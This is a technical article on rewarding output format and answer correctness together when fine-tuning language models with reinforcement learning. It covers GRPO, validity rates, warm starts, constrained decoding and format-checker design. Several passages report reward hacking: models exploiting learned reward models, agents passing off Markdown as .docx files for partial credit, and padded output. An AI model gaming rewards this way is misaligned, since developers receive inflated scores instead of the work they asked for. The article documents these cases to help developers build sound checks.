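# Rewarding valid format and correct answers together when fine-tuning language models

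## How a format reward and an accuracy reward train a model

Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to many problems, each answer gets a score, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In one common variety, two small programs do the scoring. The first gives a format reward if the output has the required structure, such as reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another, regardless of the content. The second gives an accuracy reward if the final answer is right.

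Structured intermediate output is text that the model must produce in a set form before it gives its answer. It can be tagged reasoning, a search query, a software call or a data record. A developer who wants this output has to decide whether to reward it separately, and how much. The choice depends on how training turns scores into changes in the model.

### Training with automatic checks

The developer takes a prompt, such as a maths problem, from a pool of problems with known answers, and the model writes several complete outputs for it. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs. Each complete output is a rollout, and the rollouts for the same prompt form a group. A program scores every rollout, and an update then adjusts the model's parameters to make the better-scoring rollouts slightly more probable and the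 worse-scoring ones slightly less. The process then repeats with new prompts.

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example outputs, this kind of reinforcement learning gives the model no example solutions. It can only strengthen what the model already produces some of the time.

The method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the term to Tülu 3, an open recipe for the later stages of training. The older approach scores outputs with a learned reward model, a second neural network trained on examples of human preferences. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book, a program is preferable where the task allows one because it returns the same score every time, takes very little compute, and lets the developer know exactly which computation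 the model is being trained to satisfy. A learned reward model is an approximation, and the model being trained can exploit its errors. Developers still fall back on learned reward models for the many tasks that have no answer a program can check. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) classifies accuracy and format rules as "predefined rules", one of several sources of automated feedback alongside judge models and tools such as compilers.

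### One output and its two scores

Take this prompt: a teacher needs 150 pens, pens come in packs of 12, how many packs must she buy? The instructions ask for reasoning inside think tags and a final answer inside answer tags. One rollout might read:

```
‹think› 150 / 12 = 12.5. The shop sells only whole packs,
so she needs 13. ‹/think›
‹answer›13‹/answer›
```

The format check tests whether this text has one pair of think tags, then one pair of answer tags, with nothing after them. It does, so the output gets a reward of 1, as it would even if the text between the tags were nonsense. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes the accuracy check as extracting a substring, normalising it and comparing it with a reference. Here the program extracts "13", strips any stray spaces, finds that it equals the stored answer and gives another 1. *Guided-RLVR* (2026) trains on maths problems this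 way, reading the answer tags with a regular expression (a text-matching pattern) and combining the two rewards in a weighted sum.

Now suppose that the model writes three more rollouts for the same prompt.

| Rollout | What the model wrote | Format reward | Accuracy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tagged reasoning, tagged answer 13 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Tagged reasoning, tagged answer 12 | 1 | 0 |
| C | Correct reasoning without tags, ending "so she needs 13 packs" | 0 | 0 |
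| D | Tagged reasoning, tagged answer 12.5 | 1 | 0 |

Rollout C contains the right answer but gets no reward for it, because the program looks for the answer between answer tags and C has none. A looser rule, such as taking the last number in the text, would give C credit, but it would misread any output that ends by mentioning another number. Most developers therefore require a marker. The checker in *Omni-R1* (2026), for instance, compares answers only after it finds a phrase like "Final Answer:".

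An accuracy reward nearly always depends partly on format, and the effect can be large. Gupta and Joshi report that the extraction step alone can shift scores on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, by up to 10 points, and that rule-based answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Xin rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning and ran them through four widely used checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. In the two checkers that did worst, most failures came from white space and punctuation, and a trailing full stop could be enough to cause a rejection.

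An accuracy reward can also teach format without a format reward. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced this effect on purpose in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training two small models (Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B) on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with a checker that gave zero to correct answers written in one common piece of mathematical notation. The models first dropped the notation and then got better at the sums. They eventually earned about as much reward as models trained with a faultless checker, though they took longer to get there. This worked only because some outputs already avoided the notation and could score. If every output had used it, every score would have been zero and the models would have had nothing to learn from.

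### Why the accuracy reward is sparse

The accuracy reward arrives once, at the end of a rollout that may run to thousands of tokens (the word pieces in which a model reads and writes), and on hard problems it is usually zero. Researchers call such a reward sparse. Because one number scores the whole text, a rollout that fails through one mistake in forty steps gets the same zero as a page of gibberish or rollout C, and the zero does not show which step was wrong.

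A format reward is usually much easier to earn than an accuracy reward, at least when the prompt specifies the structure. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), the model had to fill four tagged fields and state a confidence between 0 and 1. The format reward became nearly perfect early in training under all three methods compared.

### From scores to an update

Most of the work on two-part rewards uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains an extra network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect from a given point in the text. GRPO does away with that network and takes the average score of the group as the expectation. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

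Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread around their mean. A positive advantage makes the rollout more probable and a negative one makes it less so, and the size sets the strength of the push. The push covers the whole rollout, good steps and bad alike. Two brakes keep a single update from going too far: the algorithm ignores changes in probability beyond a set ratio, and a penalty (the KL penalty) holds the policy near a reference copy of the model.

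If we score the four pen rollouts on accuracy alone, their rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. Rollout A is 0.75 above the mean and the others are 0.25 below it, so the standard deviation is the square root of (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4, or about 0.433. The advantage is 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 for A and −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58 for each of B, C and D. Some versions, such as the one in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026), divide by G − 1 inside the standard deviation, which gives advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. Training pushes C down as hard as the two wrong answers, even though its reasoning is sound.

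If all four rollouts had been wrong, every reward would equal the mean, so the differences from the mean and the standard deviation would all be zero. To avoid dividing by zero, implementations either set the advantages to zero or add a tiny constant to the denominator. The advantages are zero either way, so the prompt doesn't change the model. The same happens when all four answers are right. In both cases the computing time spent on the group is wasted, and *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) notes the same waste for models that learn to call software tools.

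Groups whose scores all agree are common. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, the chance that all G answers get the same score is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, which is high for very hard and very easy prompts. Koyluoglu gave Qwen3-1.7B 37,970 maths problems before any further training, with eight tries at each, and the model got all eight right or all eight wrong on 51.4% of them. Choosing better prompts helps, but it can't produce a signal from prompts where p is zero.

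Missing answer tags lower p, the chance that an output scores on accuracy. Suppose a model gets a problem right half the time but writes the tags in only one output out of ten, and that the two are independent. Then p is 0.05, and all eight outputs in a group score zero about 66% of the time. With tags in every output, the scores would all agree in fewer than 1% of groups. A separate format reward can take effect sooner, since about 57% of groups would contain at least one tagged output to reinforce. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show the basic reason to reward format, which is that it can make answers gradable that the accuracy check would otherwise miss. This reason weakens quickly as the share of tagged outputs rises.

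### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The two-part scheme comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped the supervised stage that normally comes first because it hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model would explore. The prompt template described a conversation in which an assistant thinks about a question and then answers it, with the reasoning inside think tags and the answer inside answer tags. The template gave no advice on how to reason because the researchers wanted to see what developed without steering the content.

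DeepSeek trained the model with two rule-based rewards. The accuracy reward was for correct answers. On maths problems, the model had to give its final answer in a specified form, such as inside a box, so that a rule could check it. On programming problems, the system ran the code against test cases. The format reward was for putting the reasoning between the think tags. DeepSeek added the two rewards "with the same weight", so the format weight w, meaning the size of the format reward when the accuracy reward is worth 1, was 1. With this weighting, the four pen rollouts would score 2, 1, 0 and 1, which places two wrong answers above a right one without tags.

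DeepSeek said it used the tags to mark off the thought process, which makes the output easier to interpret and analyse. It did not argue that they improve the answers. Grading maths problems required a boxed answer, but this was already a condition of the accuracy reward.

DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale training, and because retraining them takes computing power and complicates the process. The first problem appeared again in later work, when DeepSeek trained with a learned model of helpfulness and the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, fell.

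The run took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question. During training, the model's average single-attempt score over many samples on AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among many samples raised the final score to 86.7%.

Later projects copied the pattern and changed the numbers. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues at Tencent, 2025) adapted the template slightly, gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and multiplied a format reward of 1 or 0 by 0.5. The difference in reward between right and wrong answers was therefore four times the difference between valid and invalid formats. Secondhand accounts of DeepSeek's original format weight are not always reliable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts it at 0.1, which contradicts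 DeepSeek's own description.

Both rewards were on throughout training, so the 62-point rise on AIME doesn't show how much the format reward contributed. Measuring that would require training again from the same starting model with the format weight at zero and nothing else changed, as *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) did for a model that grades other models' answers. DeepSeek did test one reward by removing it, but that was a reward for keeping to one language, which it added in the later DeepSeek-R1. The accuracy reward did not necessarily cause the whole rise either, because in *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) a reward for format alone raised a model's average accuracy over eight sampled answers from 42.5% to 60.3%.

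### The structures that models now learn this way

Reasoning tags remain the most common case, and developers have added fields to them. *REC-RL* (2026), which trains a model to count the objects in a picture that fit a description, requires the model to give a range after its reasoning and before the final number. Other formats allow software to use the output. A model that searches the web writes a query in a set form, and a program runs it and pastes in the results before the model continues. If the query is malformed, no results come back. A tool call must name a tool and supply arguments that the tool accepts. A record in JSON, a text format for named fields and values, must parse before other software can read it. Some developers also use tags to make the model work in a set order. *Mental-R1* (2026), which trains a model to assess mental health from text, requires a fixed series of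 stage tags inside the reasoning. Each must appear exactly once, in order, and must not be empty. An output that meets every condition receives a fixed bonus, and one that misses any of them receives a penalty of the same size.

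## Deciding whether format needs a reward of its own

A format reward is only one way to get gradable answers. A developer can also ask for the format in the prompt, or score unreadable outputs zero so that the model learns the format from the accuracy reward. They can also fine-tune the model on examples first (a warm start) or block invalid text as the model writes (constrained decoding). The choice depends mainly on how often the model produces the format before training.

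### Prompts and strict extractors

A prompt template takes almost no effort to add, and it can include the first piece of the structure it describes. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026), which trains models on deductive reasoning, ends its prompt with an opening think tag, so the model's output starts inside the reasoning. In preliminary experiments, this helped the model keep to the format, and on one dataset a worked example in the prompt made training more stable.

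Prompts sometimes fail for trivial reasons that can be fixed without reinforcement learning. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), none of GPT-4o's answers to a fixed prompt asking for JSON would parse, because the model wrapped each record in Markdown code fences. A more forgiving parser recovered the answers, and 95.7% of them were right.

If a strict extractor can't read an output, that output earns zero, so the accuracy reward already implicitly requires valid format. The extractor in *What Broke & Why* returns nothing unless the output contains exactly one boxed answer. *InftyThink+* (2026) argues that such a requirement makes a separate format reward largely redundant. Its model reasons in rounds, and a program parses each round's reasoning and summary to build the next prompt. Malformed output stops the loop before the model reaches an answer, so it earns close to nothing. A separate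 format reward might only teach the model to match the template.

This is an argument rather than an experiment, and it assumes that enough rollouts are formatted correctly in every round. A model that formats each round correctly 80% of the time will format five in a row correctly about 33% of the time. At 30% per round, that falls to about 0.2%.

A correctness reward enforces format implicitly only if invalid output cannot earn it. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026), agents had to deliver files such as spreadsheets and Word documents, and a simulated user scored the text against a rubric. An agent could write plain Markdown into a file with a .docx name and still get partial credit, and agents did this more often as training went on. The remedy multiplied the rubric score by 1 for a valid file and by 0 otherwise. Without this rule, the training reward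 of a small Gemma 4 model collapsed after step 40. With it, the reward rose steadily, even though valid files earned no bonus.

An accuracy reward reinforces only the structure that the answer extractor needs. If the extractor checks only for answer tags, an output can leave out the think tags and still earn the full reward. A developer who needs other structure has to make it a condition of the accuracy reward or reward it separately.

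### The starting validity rate

From here on, let p be the starting validity rate: the share of the starting model's outputs that pass the format check under the chosen prompt. (The previous section used the same letter for the chance of scoring on accuracy.) If the rollouts are independent, all G of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ, so a group contains at least one valid rollout with probability

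1 − (1 − p)ᴳ

For a group of 16, this is about 15% when p is 1% and 99.7% when p is 30%.

An output earns the accuracy reward only if its format is valid and its answer is correct. If a fraction q of valid outputs are correct, pq replaces p in the formula. The table uses groups of 16 and sets q at 20%.

| Starting validity rate p | Groups with a valid rollout | Groups with a valid and correct rollout |
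|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 15% | 3% |
| 10% | 81% | 28% |
| 30% | 99.7% | 63% |
| 100% | 100% | 97% |

At p = 1%, a format reward has something to reinforce in nearly five times as many groups as an accuracy reward does. At 30%, the ratio falls to 1.6. At 100%, the format reward has no effect, because every rollout earns it, which leaves the advantages unchanged.

Learning can start from a low p because each training step covers many groups. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 512 rollouts per step, so at p = 1%, about five would be valid and one of those would also be correct. GRPO strongly reinforces a lone success. In a group with one reward of 1 and fifteen of 0, the successful rollout gets an advantage of 3.87. An accuracy reward alone could therefore start the learning, though slowly. At p = 0.01%, a valid output would appear only about once every twenty steps, so even a format reward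 would rarely have one to reinforce. A format reward therefore helps most when the model produces the structure occasionally, and can do little if the model never does.

### Training on accuracy alone

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for leaving out the format reward. Like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, their work trained base models, which are pretrained models not yet tuned to follow instructions. Their main runs used Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The prompt template described the think and answer tags, required the model to put its answer between the answer tags, and ended with an opening think tag. A program compared the text between the answer tags with the reference answer and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

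The base models wrote well-formed outputs "in high probability" from the start, and the share rose quickly in early training. The 32B model beat DeepSeek's own run from the same base model on AIME 2024 and two other benchmarks, in a tenth of the training steps. This shows that the model could do without a format reward, but not that dropping the reward helped, because the two projects also used different data and different algorithms (Hu and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization). Sampling 64 rollouts per prompt also made it more likely that at least one would be useful. Even if each rollout has only a 1% chance of being valid, a group of 64 contains a valid one 47% of the time.

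*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a survey of DeepSeek-R1 replications (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), cites this finding when it says that format rewards may be unnecessary in some cases. Among the successful projects it lists, Logic-RL and TinyZero rewarded format, while Oat-Zero and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero did not. All except MiMo-7B-RL-Zero started from Qwen2.5 models, which may be unusually easy to start from. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the Tencent group in the previous section, point out in *SimpleRL-Zoo* that Qwen2.5 base models already follow instructions well. They attribute this to the large amount of synthetic text in the pretraining data.

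*SimpleRL-Zoo* trained ten base models, including Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek-Math models, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Accuracy improved in all ten. Llama-3.1-8B's average over six maths benchmarks rose from 10.6% to 22.0%, and Mistral-7B's rose from 5.3% to 18.6%. The weaker models got simpler prompts because complicated ones had made their training unstable.

The team then tested a strict rule, which gave −1 to any output that broke the required format, such as a final answer outside a box. Under this rule, Llama-3.1-8B's outputs quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start and did well for a while, but later its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter. Zeng and colleagues conclude that rigid format rules penalize correct attempts and so discourage exploration. That fits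 Llama, which often missed the format early on, better than Qwen, since a model that already complies should seldom be penalized, and the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

The comparison was between a penalty and a checker that accepted correct answers without the format, so it doesn't show how a small bonus would have done. But the result also applies to large format weights. With the penalty, a correct answer in the right format scores 1, a wrong one in the right format 0, and a malformed output −1. Adding 1 to each gives 2, 1 and 0, the scores that the pen rollouts got under DeepSeek's equal weights. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so the two sets of scores give identical advantages. Llama's collapse is therefore evidence against a format weight of 1 on a weak starting model as much as it is evidence against penalties.

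### When a format reward can't get training started

In *COPO*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a case where the format reward failed. They trained the base versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on a set of competition-style maths problems. The models struggled to put the answer on a last line in the required form, so the researchers gave 0 for a missing or unreadable answer, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one, and 1 for a correct one. After 300 steps the average reward showed no upward trend and was still below 0.1, the average a model would get if all its answers were readable but wrong.

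The models probably produced the format too rarely or too erratically for training to reinforce it. The small size of the format reward is probably not the cause, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a single 0.1 among zeros gets the same advantage as a single 1 among zeros.

The instruction-tuned version of the 0.5B model did learn the format, within 40 steps. It then made no further progress, because it found almost no correct answers and most prompts gave zero advantage. According to *What Broke & Why*, a format reward at 1 with accuracy at exactly 0 is the most common complaint in community threads about this kind of training. The book recommends rewarding format only when the answer is also right. This prevents the model from earning reward for format alone, but it also removes the early signal that the format reward was meant to provide, so it doesn't help a model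 that can't solve the problems.

Han and colleagues suggest that small base models may need easier data or a warm start before reinforcement learning can work. *SimpleRL-Zoo* supports the point about data. The same 0.5B base model, trained there on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH with a simplified prompt and no format reward, improved from 12.1% to 20.9% on average. Other settings differed too, but the contrast suggests that p and q depend on the prompt and problems as well as the model, and that changing the prompt or problems can help where a format reward does not.

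### Warm starts

A warm start raises p directly, because the examples are all in the required form. In 2026 it was common where the format was more than a pair of tags. *MemRetriever* (2026), which trains a model to search a long-term memory, gives the usual reason: a model that hasn't mastered the protocol produces broken JSON and incomplete tool calls, so fewer rollouts are usable and the reward is noisier. *TRACE* (2026) used example runs by Claude Opus 4.8 to teach a 35-billion-parameter model its answer format and how to query a database over several turns. The base model in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) didn't reliably write even the tags, and the developers fixed this before starting GRPO.

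*Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026), on recognising hateful memes, reports that GRPO brings limited benefits without a warm start because the model struggles to learn the structure and the task at once. In *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules* (2026), which trains a model to reason about its interactions with an environment, a warm start followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone on every measure. The paper attributes the difference to the model's weak starting state when it had no warm start. The warm-start examples also taught the model how to do the task, so the gain can't be credited to format alone.

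Sometimes the supervised warm start produces most of the improvement. Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, studied tool calls that fail because the model fills in a value in the wrong language, such as English for a Spanish request. Supervised fine-tuning alone corrected a large share of these errors and sometimes matched or beat reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning added modest gains, mostly on unfamiliar tools and in preserving the model's general reasoning ability.

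*SimpleRL-Zoo* provides the main evidence against warm starts. It fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short, high-quality maths solutions for either 100 or 500 steps, then ran reinforcement learning on each version and on the original base model. The fine-tuned versions started well ahead but levelled off at a lower accuracy than the base model, and the 500-step version did worse than the 100-step one. They also developed less of the checking and backtracking that the base model learned during reinforcement learning.

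These findings are compatible. Short solutions teach a format, but they also teach the model to reason briefly, which may be what limits its eventual performance. Zeng and colleagues suggest using examples with long reasoning instead. When a model has to learn a tool protocol from nothing, getting it to succeed at all may matter more than how well it eventually performs. The safest compromise is a brief warm start that stops once the outputs are mostly valid. For models that ignore the answer format, *What Broke & Why* recommends a few hundred worked solutions.

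### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding guarantees valid format without any training. A program compares the text so far with a grammar, sets the probability of every token that would violate the grammar to zero, and rescales the rest to sum to one. Every finished output then passes the format check, so all of them would receive the same format reward.

The worry is that the constraint makes models reason worse, as several earlier studies had found. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, trace most of the loss to differences in the prompts and output formats that those studies compared. Their proof takes a fixed piece of reasoning and a correct answer that the grammar allows. Let P be the probability that the model writes that answer unaided, and Zₜ the total probability that it gives to permitted tokens at step t along the way. With the constraint, the probability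 becomes

P / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

No Zₜ exceeds 1, so the result can't be smaller than P. Suppose the model writes the correct record 60% of the time without the constraint, but gives the opening brace that the grammar requires a probability of only 80%. If it makes no other format errors, the constraint raises its accuracy to 0.6 / 0.8 = 75%.

In experiments on eleven open models, constrained decoding matched or beat free decoding when the prompt and output format stayed the same. On a task where models give the last letters of four names, constrained decoding raised the accuracy of six Qwen models by 2.8 to 5.8 points. Much of the benefit came from ruling out impossible answers, such as those without exactly four letters, rather than from enforcing the format.

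The proof doesn't cover constraints on the reasoning, where results are mixed. Forcing the model to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on AIME 2026 by 6.6 points. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that rigid schemas may especially hurt models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, which have to fit their reasoning around field names and quotation marks and can give a wrong answer in a valid record. Letting the model reason freely and constraining only the answer is sensible, and it added fewer than 15 tokens per output in tests by Nguyen and colleagues.

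Constrained decoding is also slower. *When Correct Isn't Usable* found that it took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as a plain prompt on GSM8K. *RL-Struct* (Hu and Wu, 2025) compared three methods on a single task, writing recipes as JSON with Qwen3-4B. Supervised fine-tuning produced valid JSON 72.1% of the time, reinforcement learning with explicit format rewards 92.1%, and constrained decoding 100%, but constrained decoding took up to six times as long. One recipe dataset is thin evidence, but a trade-off between speed and validity is plausible.

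The two methods can also work together. *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps enforcing a grammar while using reinforcement learning to adapt the model to it, and rewards the quality of the content. Across three tasks and three model sizes, this improved on ordinary constrained decoding by an average of 9.8 points.

### A decision rule

Before choosing, a developer should sample a few hundred outputs with the intended prompt and length limit, measure p, and read the failures. Some failures are unrelated to whether the model has learned the format. *What Broke & Why* describes an evaluation in which Qwen3 used all 512 of its tokens on reasoning before it could write the boxed answer. With a longer limit and thinking mode off, the base model scored 89.5%.

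With groups of about 16, the arithmetic and the experiments suggest roughly the following:

- **p above about 30%:** use a strict extractor and no format reward, provided that the accuracy check reads all the structure that matters.
- **p between about 1% and 30%:** try a simpler prompt first. If that isn't enough, add a small format reward, which will have done its job once most outputs are valid.
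- **p below about 1%:** use a brief warm start. If the structure is only a short record at the end, constrained decoding may be simpler, as long as it can also run when the model is in use.

In every case q needs checking too. If valid outputs are almost never correct, the model needs easier problems, whatever happens to the format.

The boundaries are rough because they move with the group size, the number of prompts per step and q, and because an average p can hide prompts on which the model never gets the format right. None of the experiments above varied p while holding everything else fixed. The clearest tests of training without a format reward date from 2025 and used models of at most 32 billion parameters on maths problems with simple formats. Most of the 2026 projects described here that involved tool calls or longer protocols began with a warm start, so they don't show how often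 a good prompt and a strict extractor would have been enough.

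## Writing the format check

Training pushes the model towards whatever output the format check accepts, including output it accepts by mistake. A series of simple tests that stops at the first failure and logs the reason is easier to get right than one long text-matching pattern. The order of the tests matters because one fault often causes others. For example, an output that hits the length limit usually lacks its closing tags as well. If the check tested for tags first, it would log missing tags as the reason, and the developer would rewrite the prompt when the problem was the length limit.

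### The tests in order

Suppose the model must now answer the pen problem with reasoning between think tags, followed by a JSON record between answer tags. The record has two text fields, "answer" and "unit". Storing the answer as text lets the model write a fraction such as 1/2, which isn't a valid JSON number.

```
TAGS = [‹think›, ‹/think›, ‹answer›, ‹/answer›]

check(text, finished):
    if not finished:                             fail "truncated"
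    for each tag in TAGS:
        if text does not contain it exactly once: fail "tag count"
    if TAGS are not in the listed order:         fail "tag order"
    if any text lies outside the two blocks:     fail "stray text"
    if either block is blank:                    fail "empty section"
    record = parse_json(answer block)
    if record is not a JSON object:              fail "bad JSON"
    if "answer" or "unit" is missing,
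       or either is not a string:                fail "fields"
    value = to_number(record["answer"])
    if there is no value:                        fail "no answer"
    pass, and give value to the accuracy check
```

The software that generates the text sets "finished" to true if the model ended the output itself and to false if the output hit the length limit. The checker counts each tag separately because a pattern for an opening tag, some text and a closing tag will also match an output with three answers.

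Models make formatting mistakes even after a warm start. *VideoBrain* (2026), which trains a model to choose which frames of a long video to examine, lists extra tool-call tags, empty content between tags and malformed JSON. Without the format check, the model tended to make many duplicate tool calls.

The test for empty sections is weak, since a single full stop passes it. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) adds a reward for outputs whose length falls between two thresholds. That rules out one-word reasoning, but the model can still pad its output.

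Before training starts, the developer should run the checker on a handful of outputs, good and bad. Here are six for the pen problem, whose answer is 13:

| Output | Text | Format check | Accuracy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ‹think›150 / 12 = 12.5, so 13‹/think› ‹answer›{"answer": "13", "unit": "packs"}‹/answer› | pass | 1 |
| B | Same as A, with nothing between the think tags | empty section | 0 |
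| C | Same as A, then a second answer block containing "12" | tag count | 0 |
| D | ‹think›150 / 12 = 12.5, and the shop | truncated | 0 |
| E | Same as A, but with 13 as a number: {"answer": 13, "unit": "packs"} | fields | 0 |
| F | Same as A, but with "12" as the answer | pass | 0 |

Output F passes because the format check ignores whether the answer is right. Output B fails despite its correct answer, which is reasonable only if the developer needs the reasoning. Output C must fail, because a checker that accepted any matching answer would reward the model for guessing several times.

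Output E fails because of a fault in the checker. The model solved the problem and wrote a sensible record, but it left out a pair of quotation marks. If the software that reads the record can handle a number, the checker should accept one too. Otherwise, the prompt should state the required type. Either fix takes minutes before training, whereas a run with the faulty checker would penalise every output like E.

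### Outputs that run out of room

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, describes a run in which the length limit alone prevented any learning. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines a few given numbers to reach a target. With a limit of 256 tokens, every rollout hit the limit before finishing. They all failed the format check, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from.

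Verma raised the token limit to 1,024 in the final version. Only about 3% of rollouts then hit it, and the reward reached 2.96 out of about 3. The reward function and the algorithm had not been the problem. Before changing the algorithm to fix a flat reward, Verma recommends checking whether the rollouts finish, whether the program extracts an answer from them, and whether scores vary within groups.

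Partial truncation is easier to miss. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), 9.8% of outputs yielded no answer under a 1,024-token limit, and almost all of these were truncated. Raising the limit to 5,120 tokens cut the failures to 3.3%. *Phantom Gains* (2026) reports a more extreme case. A model learned from its teacher to work through cases at length, and at one checkpoint 65.3% of its outputs hit a 2,048-token limit. Accuracy among finished outputs had risen from 65.6% to 84.5%, but the overall score made the training look like the most harmful method in the study. The accuracy among finished outputs may overstate the improvement, because easier problems tend to need fewer tokens. Even so, logging the truncation rate at each checkpoint would have shown that truncation needed investigating.

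### Extracting and comparing answers

For maths answers in free text, Verma's strict extractor finds the end of the box by counting opening and closing braces, because the boxed answer can also contain braces. A simple pattern that stops at the first closing brace would extract only `\frac{1` from `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`.

An extractor that takes the last number in the text returns a number for nearly every output, even when the model hasn't given an answer. In output D above, it would return 12.5 from an unfinished calculation. A strict extractor returns fewer answers, so the developer can see how many outputs are malformed.

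Once the program has the answer, it should compare values rather than strings. A string comparison treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers, as it does 12 and 12.0. Verma uses the math_verify library, which recognises many equivalent forms.

One example of how a false rejection affects training is a problem whose reference answer is 0.5 and a group of four rollouts that answer 0.5, 1/2, 2 and 0.25.

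| Answer | Reward by string | Advantage | Reward by value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.73 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |

The string comparison makes training suppress the correct 1/2 as strongly as the two wrong answers and reinforce the decimal more than it should. The model therefore learns both to solve the problem and to write decimals, as happened when Egashira and colleagues made their checker reject one notation.

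Comparing answers by value requires a tolerance when the reference is rounded, since 1/3 doesn't equal 0.33. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* accepts a number if its error, divided by the reference value, is below a threshold. This suits values that a model reads off a chart, but not whole-number answers. With a threshold of 5%, the checker would accept 12.5 packs of pens in place of 13, because the error is 3.8%. The formula is also undefined when the reference is zero.

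### Named reasoning stages

*Mental-R1* applies the same tests to a richer structure. Before the model answers a question about a writer's mental health, it must work through five stages from appraisal theory, a psychological account of how people's judgements about events shape their reactions. For a student who writes that exams start on Monday and that sleep is impossible, a valid output to a question about stress might be:

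```
‹think›
‹stimulus›Exams start on Monday.‹/stimulus›
‹primary_appraisal›The writer sees them as a threat.‹/primary_appraisal›
‹secondary_appraisal›The writer mentions no way to cope.‹/secondary_appraisal›
‹reaction›The writer can't sleep.‹/reaction›
‹mental_state›This suggests stress.‹/mental_state›
‹/think›
‹answer›Yes‹/answer›
```

The check tests the outer tags, then the five stages inside the think block, and finally whether the answer is empty. A valid output gets a reward of 0.5 and any other gets -0.5, so swapping the last two stages gets the same penalty as leaving out all five. The reward for the answer is 1 if it is correct and -1 if it is wrong, multiplied by a weight that is larger for rare labels and small datasets. When the weight is below 0.5, valid format counts for more than a correct answer.

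During training, the algorithm also uses the tags to locate the stages, and encourages varied wording in the early ones and more confident wording in the later ones. But the check doesn't verify that a stage's content matches its name, so an output with the word "none" in all five stages would pass.

To test the stages, the researchers trained a version that instead divided the reasoning into five parts of roughly equal length. Its weighted F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, was lower on all eight datasets, and the average fell from 65.3 to 62.1. The result supports the staged reasoning, but it doesn't show that the reward was necessary. This version lost both the instructions about the stages and the checks that enforced them, so the prompt alone might have been enough.

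### All-or-nothing scores and partial credit

A model is more likely to fail the format check when the required structure has many parts. If a model gets each of six sections right half the time, and the sections are independent, only 1.6% of its outputs pass a check that requires all six. In groups of four, the size that *Mental-R1* used, about 6% would contain a valid output. A score that gives credit for each correct section would be higher for an output with five than for one with two, so it could guide the model towards the full structure. However, it would also reward output that no program can use.

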